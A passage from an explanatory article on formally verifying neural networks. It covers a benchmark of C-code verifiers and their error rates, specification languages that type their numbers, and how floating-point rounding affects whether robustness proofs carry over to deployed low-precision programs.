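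The tested networks were tiny, with two to five numbers per node in the hidden layers. Even so, going from one-node to two-node graphs made verification much slower. Chernobrovkin and colleagues present the tool as a proof of concept and a baseline for later work.

### Verifying the C code

One can verify the source code of ordinary networks, too. The software-level study tested eight general-purpose C verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 cases that range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property being checked holds in 450 cases and fails in 462.

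The benchmark includes the correct answer for each case. For mathematical functions and activations, the researchers tested textbook properties, such as log(exp(x)) = x, on every 32-bit input. Sixteen of the 58 properties of mathematical functions failed, as did 13 of the 57 properties of activations. In 370 of the larger cases, the answer follows from how the researchers built the layer or network, and in 96 they found it by trying every input in a given range. The other 331 cases come from the two competition benchmarks. Their 206 "unsafe" answers rest on the counterexamples that still worked in C, but their 125 "safe" answers come from verifiers that model networks over the reals, and the researchers accepted these on trust.

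Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per case. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of the cases and an incorrect one in 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong, though results differed widely between tools. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have been right in 51% of the cases.

Many of the C programs call standard functions such as exp, whose exact results depend on the library. In a separate experiment, the researchers supplied the source code of these functions, but this helped only slightly. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. All five researchers also develop ESBMC, one of the eight tools, which they ran unchanged.

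### What the remedies guarantee

A specification can state which kind of numbers it is about. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) compares the same robustness claim about images in two specification languages. In its example, CAISAR types the pixels as 64-bit floating-point numbers, while Vehicle uses rational numbers. VNN-LIB 2.0 queries also declare a type for each variable.

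A type makes the claim precise, but it does not guarantee that the solver uses the corresponding arithmetic. CAISAR can pass its queries to existing network verifiers, most of which reason over the reals. The network file can also leave the computation underspecified. ONNX, the usual file format for networks, does not necessarily fix the order of additions, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence without a mathematical definition. A working group is preparing a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

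Outward rounding protects against rounding errors inside the verifier. The verifier rounds each interval's lower bound down and its upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact value. A "robust" answer is then valid for the real-valued network, even though the verifier used floating point. It is valid for the deployed program only if the intervals also allow for every rounding step in that program. Henzinger and colleagues mention methods that do this but describe them as incomplete, since the wider intervals can produce the answer "unknown".

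Checking a proof certificate in exact rational arithmetic removes rounding errors from the verifier's final argument. A successful check guarantees the result for the real-valued network but not for the deployed one. A counterexample can be tested by running the deployed program on it.

A robustness proof over the reals extends to the deployed program if we can prove that the score stays above some positive margin and that rounding changes it by less than that margin. For the small network in 16-bit arithmetic with ε below 1/4, converting the inputs changes the score by at most 0.00195, and rounding inside the network changes it by at most the same amount, for a total of about 0.0039. At ε = 0.249 the lowest score over the reals is 0.004, so the 16-bit program also outputs the positive class throughout the ball. At ε = 0.2499 the lowest score is only 0.0004, which is less than the rounding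 bound, and the class flips there, as shown earlier.

In larger networks, the bound on the rounding error can grow too large to be useful. A standard bound for a sum, which holds for any order of additions, multiplies the number of terms by the relative error of one addition and by the sum of the terms' absolute values. For 784 terms, the bound is about 0.005% of the sum of absolute values in 32-bit floating point and about 38% in 16-bit. Robustness margins are rarely large enough to absorb a 38% error, so low-precision networks often need a bit-exact check or a program that computes sums at higher precision.
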